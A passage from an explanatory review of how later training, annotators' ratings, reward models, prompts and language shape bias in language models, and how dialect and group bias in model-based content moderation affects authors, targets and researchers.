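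In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared the base and tuned versions of seven small open-weight models, four of them Chinese, so the company was the same within each comparison. They tested the models on stories about conflicts between two countries. In one story, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace, and that country shoots it down. The model had to choose which country acted more justifiably and, separately, which acted less justifiably. Bladon and Bent swapped the countries' roles and order, and kept only the 31 of 79 stories in which the models' preferences usually reversed when the question did.

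The base version of Qwen 2.5 7B was close to neutral on China, but the tuned version favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1. No other tuned model clearly favoured China. In six of the seven model families, tuning shifted the model towards China if its maker was Chinese and away from China if its maker was Western. With only seven families, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance one time in eight.

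Bladon and Bent conclude that the preference comes from later training. Their comparison isolates that stage, but a base model could have a preference that multiple-choice questions do not reveal. Qwen's preference also depended on the format. When it first wrote a sentence or two of reasoning, it chose China about as often as the other country, although its probabilities still leaned towards China. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of raters from that of example answers and safety training, or show that Alibaba, which makes Qwen, wanted this result.

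### What later training adds

Ceron and colleagues found a slant already present in base models, whereas Bladon and Bent found almost none. The two studies asked about different things, policies in one and countries in the other. They may also have picked up different kinds of preference. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, followed Olmo 3 7B through every released stage of its training, using 4,442 arbitrary choices such as naming a random popular butterfly. They asked each question 30 times directly and then in 30 everyday scenarios, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. Their score for a preference is

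depth = share of direct answers × share of scenario answers

where both shares refer to the answer that was most common when they asked directly. After instruction tuning, Olmo answered "Monarch" every time when asked directly and in 93 per cent of the scenarios, a depth of 0.93. Asked for a random number, it said 42 in 73 per cent of direct answers but only 13 per cent of scenarios, a depth of 0.09. Vo and colleagues call a preference deep if the direct share is above 0.65 and the depth is above 0.40, and shallow if only the direct share is high enough.

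The base model had deep preferences on 9.8 per cent of the questions, which rose only to 12.6 per cent by the end of training. Shallow preferences rose from 8.0 to 38.9 per cent. The instruction-tuned model's deepest preferences matched the base model's favourite answer 62 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for its shallowest. Pretraining therefore seems to supply many of the preferences that survive a change of context, while later training mostly adds preferences tied to a particular wording.

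Political slants may not follow the same pattern as a fondness for monarch butterflies, but some evidence on race suggests that they could. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) describes research in which models showed little prejudice when a prompt named a person's race but substantial bias when the person's use of African American English indicated it. The bias was particularly strong in models trained on human feedback. Later training may have taught them how to answer when race is mentioned without removing the associations they learned earlier.

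### Training on one group's ratings

The most direct way to test whether annotators pass on their views to a model is to train copies of it on different people's ratings. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five chatbot responses to prompts about gender on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation to train seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on one group's ratings at a time. They used equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison and had GPT-4o mini score the trained models' output.

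Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. Ali and colleagues present these differences as roughly three to five percentage points. Each comparison used the same starting models and method, so the ratings caused the difference.

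It is less certain that the groups' views caused the difference. Each response had only about three raters, so the two groups in a comparison rated partly different responses. Because all seven models learned from the same two sets of ratings, they don't provide seven independent tests of the groups. Splitting the women's ratings in half at random and training a model on each half would show how large a difference chance alone can produce. The scores also depend on GPT-4o mini's standard, so they don't show that one group's ratings produce a better model.

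What the developers did with the ratings mattered more than whose they were. Ali and colleagues also trained the models on everyone's toxicity ratings, combined in different ways. These are the changes in toxicity compared with untrained copies:

| How the researchers handled disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings | −0.229 |
| Took the majority vote | −0.158 |
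| Used one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Kept only unanimous responses | −0.039 |

The gap between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote is 0.084, more than twice the gap between women's and men's ratings. Keeping every rating also gives the model more examples to learn from, which could explain part of the advantage. But the extra examples can't explain why averaging did nearly as well, since averaging leaves one rating per response, as a majority vote does. Reducing the five-point scale to a yes-or-no judgement weakened the effect of training from −0.242 to −0.198.

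### What reward models do to raters' preferences

When developers train a reward model, even the raters' shared preferences can come out weaker or stronger than they went in. The usual method assumes that the odds of people preferring answer A to answer B are e^(reward of A − reward of B). If six raters in ten prefer a blunt answer to a tactful one, the odds are 1.5 and the reward difference is about 0.41. Preference training then aims for

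new odds = old odds × e^(β × reward difference)

where β is larger when developers let the model move further from its starting point. Suppose the model begins by giving the two answers equally often. With β at 1, it will give the blunt answer 60 per cent of the time, just as the raters would. With β at 0.5 the figure is 55 per cent, which dilutes their preference, and with β at 5 it is 88 per cent, which amplifies it. In that last case, the four raters who preferred tact have almost no effect on what users see. Ali and colleagues cite work that calls the extreme form "preference collapse".

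The model's odds before preference training also affect the result. If it starts out four times as likely to give the tactful answer as the blunt one, then with β at 1 it will give the blunt answer only 27 per cent of the time after training, even though most raters prefer that answer.

The starting model can also influence the rewards, because developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, scored every token in the vocabulary of ten reward models as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Meta's Llama gave higher scores to words about personal achievement and freedom, while those built on Google's Gemma gave higher scores to words about love and relationships. In one pair trained by the same developer on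 the same preference data, the highest-scoring answer was "Love" for the Gemma version and "Freedom" for the Llama version.

To find the cause, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on small versions of Llama and Gemma, with identical comparisons and settings. The gap between the two narrowed early in training on about 77,000 comparisons but did not close. With a second dataset, they needed roughly 100,000 comparisons to remove most of it, and a gap remained between each model and Qwen. Because only the starting model differed, these experiments show that the same raters' preferences can produce different reward models. The researchers also found the difference between Llama and Gemma in the pretrained versions, before any tuning. The results cover mainly single-word answers and two kinds of value, so they don't show how much of a political slant would survive in the same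 way.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used the OpinionQA polls to measure which Americans' opinions reward models match most closely. Seven reward models ranked the demographic groups similarly, with an average correlation of 0.67. The closest matches were with Southerners and people with less formal education. By contrast, Santurkar and colleagues had found that language models trained on human feedback were closer to educated liberals. The two studies tested different models, but their results are a reason not to assume that a chatbot will have the same slant as its reward model.

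Elle's method may favour some groups. It converts rewards into shares of opinion, so a reward model that scores all the options about equally will appear to have evenly divided opinions and will match whichever groups are most divided, whatever its raters preferred. Elle also compared the reward models with the general public rather than the people who supplied the preference data, so the study can't show whether the models kept those people's preferences.

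### Written rules, system prompts and conversations

Companies also write down how their models should behave, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite audits in which models failed to follow such documents. An audit compares intended with actual behaviour, but it can't show which behaviour the document caused. The document often affects the model indirectly, for instance when raters receive guidelines based on it, so its influence can be mistaken for the raters' own. To separate the two influences, a company could have the same raters judge the same responses under two versions of the guidelines and then train a model on each set of judgements.

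Changing a system prompt requires no retraining, so its effect is much easier to isolate. Bladon and Bent told the tuned Qwen model to answer "as neutrally as possible regardless of countries involved". On the question of which country had acted more justifiably, the odds in China's favour fell from about 22 to 1 to about 4 to 1, but much of the slant remained. Longer instructions can have larger effects, as Bućan and colleagues found with the ideological characters they wrote.

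A model's slant also depends on the language of the conversation. Waight and colleagues found that commercial models gave more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders in Chinese than in English. In Bladon and Bent's stories, the model from the French company Mistral disfavoured France by about 4 to 1 in English but favoured it by about 1.6 to 1 in French. The English figure is unreliable because the model gave only 9 per cent of its probability to the two permitted answers. Since these comparisons use the same model in each language, the prompt's language causes the change, but only because of what the model learned from text in that language.

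Because these layers interact, no fixed percentage of a model's slant comes from its annotators. The same ratings will affect some starting models much more than others, and a user can weaken or reverse the effect by switching languages.

### Whose position the labels produce

Suppose that a slant did come entirely from annotators' labels. It still might not be the annotators' position. Three people judge three posts, and the majority vote becomes the label:

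| | Post 1 | Post 2 | Post 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Offensive | Offensive | Fine |
| Ben | Offensive | Fine | Offensive |
| Chloe | Fine | Offensive | Offensive |
| Majority | Offensive | Offensive | Offensive |

If three annotators each find a different two of three posts offensive, a majority vote labels all three posts offensive, although no annotator thinks they all are. A model that learned these labels perfectly would be stricter than any of the annotators. Philosophers know this kind of result from juries and committees, where majority votes on separate questions can produce a set of answers that no member accepts.

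If the three annotators had agreed on every post, the labels would at least match their judgements, but they might not express the annotators' own position. That depends on what the company asked for. If Ana was applying a written policy, she was, in Coyne's terms, an extension of the designers, and her labels express a position closer to theirs. If the company asked for her own view, her labels express her position, but the model will also rate posts she never saw, and those ratings will depend partly on its pretraining.

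Ana also has no control over how the company uses her label. The company chose the annotators, the scale and the rule for combining their answers, and it can retrain the model if the result is bad. If she changes her mind about the first post, the model's ratings will stay the same.

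## Who gains and who loses

Ana's labels also affect people who had no part in producing them. When a platform uses a model trained on those labels, some readers see less abuse, some authors have their posts removed, and researchers may treat the model's output as data. If the model then labels the next batch, the company no longer has to pay Ana. A change in the model's slant can help some of these people and harm others.

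Suppose group A finds 12 of 100 posts offensive, while group B finds those 12 offensive and six more. A platform removes whatever its model labels offensive, and the model can follow either group:

| | Model follows A | Model follows B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 12 | 18 |
| Labels that match A's | 100 | 94 |
| Labels that match B's | 94 | 100 |
| Posts left up that B finds offensive | 6 | 0 |
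| Posts removed that A finds acceptable | 0 | 6 |

The agreement figures are symmetric, so they can't show which choice does more harm, and a model can agree with a group without benefiting it. The harm depends on who wrote the six posts, whom they are about and how many people would read them. If the six are threats against members of B, removing them protects B. But they might be jokes that young members of B make among themselves and that older members, who did most of the labelling, dislike. A model that agreed perfectly with B's annotators would then silence part of B.

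A small gap in agreement can also hide a large loss. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) compared labels from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash with those of individual annotators on four tasks. The models were at most about 5 per cent more likely to agree with one demographic group than with another, and the favoured group changed from task to task. Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern. In the example above, however, the gap is only six points, but the six posts are a third of the posts B finds offensive. A gap of that size does little harm if the disagreements are spread over many kinds of post, but much more if they all concern the same kind.

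### Authors who write in a dialect

The best-known evidence of harm to authors concerns African American English. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two collections of tweets that crowd workers had labelled for offensive or abusive language. A program estimated from each tweet's vocabulary how likely it was to be in African American English. In the smaller collection, of about 25,000 tweets, this probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive".

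A classifier trained on those labels wrongly flagged 46.3 per cent of the African American English tweets that annotators had not called offensive, compared with 9.0 per cent of such tweets in white-aligned English. Yet its overall accuracy was higher on African American English, at 94.3 per cent against 87.5. This is possible only if annotators had called at least seven-eighths of the African American English tweets offensive. A classifier could then score well by flagging nearly all of them. The 46.3 per cent may understate the problem, because when annotators had wrongly called a harmless tweet offensive, a classifier that repeated their mistake was counted as correct.

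The original collectors had found these tweets by searching for terms from a list of hate speech, so the tweets weren't a sample of ordinary conversation. Sap and colleagues therefore also ran their classifiers on other tweets. The classifiers were about twice as likely to call a tweet offensive or abusive if it was in African American English, and 1.5 times as likely if its author had identified as African American. This comparison assumes that tweets from both groups are equally harmless on average.

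An experiment suggests that some of the bias came from the annotators. Workers rated 1,351 tweets, and some of them first received a note about the tweet's dialect or its author's likely race. Workers without a note judged African American English tweets potentially offensive to someone 42.5 per cent of the time, compared with 33.1 per cent for those given a note about dialect and 30.1 per cent for those given one about race. The notes may have helped some workers understand the tweets better, while others may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

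*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found systematic racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets. Newer reward models have similar problems. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) reports that reward models matched human preferences 4 per cent less accurately on African American texts than on mainstream ones, and often gave the African American version a lower score.

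### Judging the speaker

A model may also judge the person who wrote a text. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners rate the same message spoken in two dialects. The researchers gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tweets in African American English and in standard American English. One version of a tweet might begin "I be so happy" and the other "I am so happy". The prompts never mentioned race. The researchers then compared the probabilities each model gave to words describing the speaker, such as "intelligent" or "lazy".

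The models associated African American English with less prestigious jobs. In invented trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7 per cent of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1 per cent when it was in standard English. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty over life imprisonment in 27.7 per cent of cases with African American English and 22.8 per cent with standard English.

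No real defendant was involved, and a system that convicts most people because of an unrelated tweet is unfit for a court whatever their dialect. The harm is inferred from the models' associations. The inference is worrying because ordinary checks would miss the problem. When Hofmann and colleagues named African Americans openly, GPT-3.5 described them much more favourably than GPT-3 had, but its associations with the dialect had not changed significantly.

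Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, applied the method to housing, using ten open-weight models and 260 sentences in four kinds of English. They measured the probability each model assigned to adjectives such as "unstable" or "trustworthy" for a tenant, neighbour or roommate. Compared with standard American English, African American English raised the probability of negative adjectives by about 17 per cent on average and lowered that of positive ones by about 11 per cent. Nigerian Standard English lowered the probability of negative adjectives by about 15 per cent.

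Nigerian Pidgin raised the probability of negative adjectives by about 13 per cent, but it raised the probability of positive ones too. For tenants, "reliable" increased more than "unreliable". This looks more like an effect of unfamiliar text than a settled prejudice, although the largest increase was for "foreign", whose probability more than doubled when the speaker was a possible neighbour. All these effects are small compared with the variation between sentences, and only modestly larger than those Abdullah and Orji found for trivial differences, such as whether a person likes red or blue. They measured probabilities inside the models, so nobody knows how many applicants, if any, a housing service would reject as a result.

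The effect may be larger when a system compares applicants directly. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C., 2026) found more dialect bias when a model judged two tweets together than when it judged each alone. Further training reduced the bias for some traits when the model judged tweets alone, but the improvement did not hold consistently when it judged them side by side.

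Information about a speaker can also change a hate speech label. The preprint of *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) describes adding a phrase such as "The [ethnicity] person said" before a statement, or having a model rewrite the statement in a dialect. In the published version, Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) report that the share of labels that changed varied by ethnicity, and that larger models were more robust. Hofmann and colleagues, however, had found that associations with dialect were more negative in larger models. A larger model can evidently label hate speech more consistently and still have negative associations with dialect that affect other tasks.

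### Authors against targets

A moderation system harms writers when it removes their harmless posts, and it harms the targets of abuse when it leaves hateful posts up. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, measured both errors in five commercial services in 2024. These are the results for three of those services on two collections, each with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. Civil Comments contains long comments written by people. ToxiGen contains partly machine-written texts, and the hate in them is mostly implicit.

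| Service | Civil Comments: harmless flagged | Civil Comments: hateful missed | ToxiGen: harmless flagged | ToxiGen: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Perspective API | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |

On ordinary comments, nearly all of Google's errors harmed authors, while most of Perspective's harmed targets. A website that switched from one to the other would shift harm between these groups. Part of the difference comes from the cut-off score for flagging a text, which the website can change. Perspective gave a hateful ToxiGen text a higher score than a harmless one about 83 per cent of the time, so a lower cut-off would have caught much more of the hateful text, though it would also have flagged more authors for harmless texts.

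Some errors heavily affected particular groups. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, though only 200 were hateful. Flagging so many non-hateful texts would do little to help people who want to discuss Jewish life. Hartmann and colleagues tested stored texts, not live platforms, and the services may have changed since.

The choice of system also affects which groups are protected. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested seven systems on more than 1.3 million sentences, made by combining 125 groups with fixed phrases. Mistral's moderation service gave hateful sentences about Christians an average score of 0.970, while Perspective gave them 0.588. For sentences about "woke people", scores ranged from 0.417 for OpenAI's service to 0.943 for Mistral's. The companies' scores don't mean exactly the same thing, so a lower score doesn't necessarily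 mean that a post stays up.

The systems also differed in how they rated slurs in friendly sentences. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, where Fasching and Lelkes work, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's service treated a slur as harmful even in a sentence calling the group "great people". Other systems gave more weight to the overall sentiment. The strict approach may spare readers who find the word painful in any context, but it removes posts by people who have reclaimed it.

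### The same sentence about different people

To compare protection fairly, researchers need hateful sentences that differ only in their target. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, filled 421 sentence templates, 325 of them hateful, with each of seven groups, including women, Muslims and immigrants. They tested DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash in September 2026. For each template, they subtracted the error rate for the other six groups from the error for one group, then averaged the differences across templates.

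All four models had an average accuracy of at least 95 per cent across hateful and harmless sentences. But Hy4 missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. The models' explanations also differed by group. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech.

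Changing only the group named in a sentence can also change whether the sentence seems to target a person or the whole group. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to one person, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to the group. DeepSeek may therefore be right that a speaker who threatens to murder "that woman" means an individual. This doesn't excuse every miss, because Hy4 also failed to flag "Women are just so sickening", which is about women in general.

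Adding a written definition that listed sex as a protected characteristic didn't reliably close the gap. Hy4's gap fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, but both changes could be due to chance. The definition, which omitted immigration status, did harm immigrants. Hy4's gap for them grew from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and its explanations cited the omission.

Most gaps between groups in wrongly flagged posts shrank when the groups were compared on the same sentences. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4 per cent of harmless sentences about Black people, against no more than 3.6 per cent for any other group. Eight of these 13 mistakes were on reclaimed slurs, which the test includes for only some groups. On matched templates, the excess for Black people was 3.6 percentage points. The errors still affect authors who use reclaimed slurs, but they reflect poor handling of those words more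 than a response to any mention of Black people.

### What researchers conclude

Unequal errors can also mislead people who don't moderate content, such as researchers. Suppose women and Muslims each receive 1,000 hateful posts, and a model misses 10 per cent of those about women and 2 per cent of those about Muslims. A researcher using its labels would count 900 posts about women and 980 about Muslims, and conclude that Muslims receive more abuse. Collecting more posts would only make the false difference look more certain. Wang and Song expect such distortions in studies of how common abuse is, though they infer this from the error rates and did not rerun any study.

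In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 models repeat 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies, then used the models' labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. The conclusion was wrong for about a third of the hypotheses with the best models and about half with small ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one that human labels supported, so these figures would include any cases in which the model was right and the annotators were not. Wrong conclusions were most likely when effects were small. A dishonest researcher could also try several models and prompts and report whichever gave the desired result.

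*When Hate Meets Facts* (Ocampo, Caselli and Ceolin, 2026) cites this work as a reason to keep people involved. One expert and one model labelled every claim in a set of online messages for whether it deserved fact-checking. A second expert settled the cases where the two disagreed, or where the model's three attempts all differed, without knowing which label came from the model. The best model agreed with the first expert on about 59 per cent of the claims, so the second expert had to read only about two in five. This saves labour without handing the decision to the model, but nobody reviews a mistake that the first expert and the model share.

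### Whether users change their minds

A chatbot's slant could also sway users' opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. These participants' posts leaned towards the assistant's side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards. This is an observed effect on opinion, but the assistant was slanted on purpose, and a survey taken straight after writing can't show whether the change lasts.

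In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) had 935 registered American voters discuss the 2024 presidential candidates with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4, none of which had instructions to persuade. Afterwards, the Democratic candidate's lead among these voters had grown from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. This before-and-after comparison can't fully separate the effect of the models' ordinary slant from the effects of thinking longer about the candidates or learning something true about them. Even so, a shift of that size would matter in a close election if it lasted until polling day and wasn't offset by everything else voters hear.

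### What model labels save

The clearest gain is financial. GPT-5.2 produced more than six times as many training labels as the human annotators, and Hakimi and colleagues paid less than a tenth as much for them in total. One classifier scored 0.771 with the model's labels and 0.726 with the human ones, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to hostile and other comments. Two of the other three classifiers also did better with the model's labels, but the third did better with the human ones, at 0.740 against 0.718. The researchers and any platform that used the better classifiers would benefit, and so would immigrants if the platform caught more of the abuse aimed at them. People who post about border control would not benefit, since GPT-5.2 labels far more of their comments hostile than human annotators do.

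Annotators both gain and lose when models do the labelling. Moderators who work for outsourcing firms may read abusive material all day, with serious effects on their mental health. Hartmann and colleagues cite pay as low as $1.80 an hour. At the pace that Hakimi and colleagues paid for, labelling all 25,974 comments once would have taken people about 83 hours, and much of what they read would have been hostile. Using a model spares them that reading but also costs them the pay for it, and none of these studies followed annotators to see what work they found instead. Annotators would still read some abusive posts, because people have to label the posts used to check the model.

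Consistency is another benefit. Under a clear platform policy, two authors who post the same sentence should get the same decision. A model with fixed settings will usually give them that, while two tired moderators may not. But this consistency doesn't guarantee equal treatment when the target of the sentence changes, as Hy4's labels for women and trans people show.

### One moderator and one model

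Consistency also changes who is harmed by errors. Suppose a team of moderators and a model each wrongly remove 5 per cent of harmless posts. If the moderators' mistakes are independent, an author who writes 20 harmless posts will lose one on average, and about a third of such authors will lose none. The model's mistakes might instead come from one expression that 5 per cent of authors use in every post. Those authors would lose all 20 posts, and the rest would lose none. The total number of wrongful removals is the same, but the model's errors in effect ban a group of people for how they write.

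Appeals also correct fewer mistakes when the same model reviews its own removals. If a second moderator reviews each removal and also errs 5 per cent of the time, independently of the first, only one harmless post in 400 stays down. The same model will usually give the same answer again, so about one in 20 stays down.

A biased moderator therefore does limited damage if colleagues don't share the bias, but they often do. The crowd workers in Sap and colleagues' 2019 study voted on each tweet, and the results were still biased against African American English. A model's owner can test it on thousands of sentences and correct it for everyone at once, whereas retraining a hundred moderators is slow and uncertain. But someone has to look for the fault, and the first attempt to correct it may fail, as the written definition did for women.

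An undetected fault matters more in a larger system. Perspective handled 500 million requests a day in 2021, according to Hartmann and colleagues, so a fault affecting one request in a thousand would have produced half a million errors daily.

A review cited in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) warns that one dominant model's outlook could come to shape moderation worldwide. The wide disagreements between models that Fasching and Lelkes measured suggest that this had not happened by 2025. If one system removed a post, its author could still try a platform that used another. But switching platforms doesn't help when different models make the same mistake. Wang and Song's four models all failed on the same 26 test sentences. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared about three. Twenty-four of these sentences abused an individual or a target outside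 the protected groups, as in "You are human garbage", and all four models called them hate speech. The test's definition of hate speech excludes such abuse, so the author of one of these sentences could be wrongly punished for hate speech on any platform that relied on one of these models.
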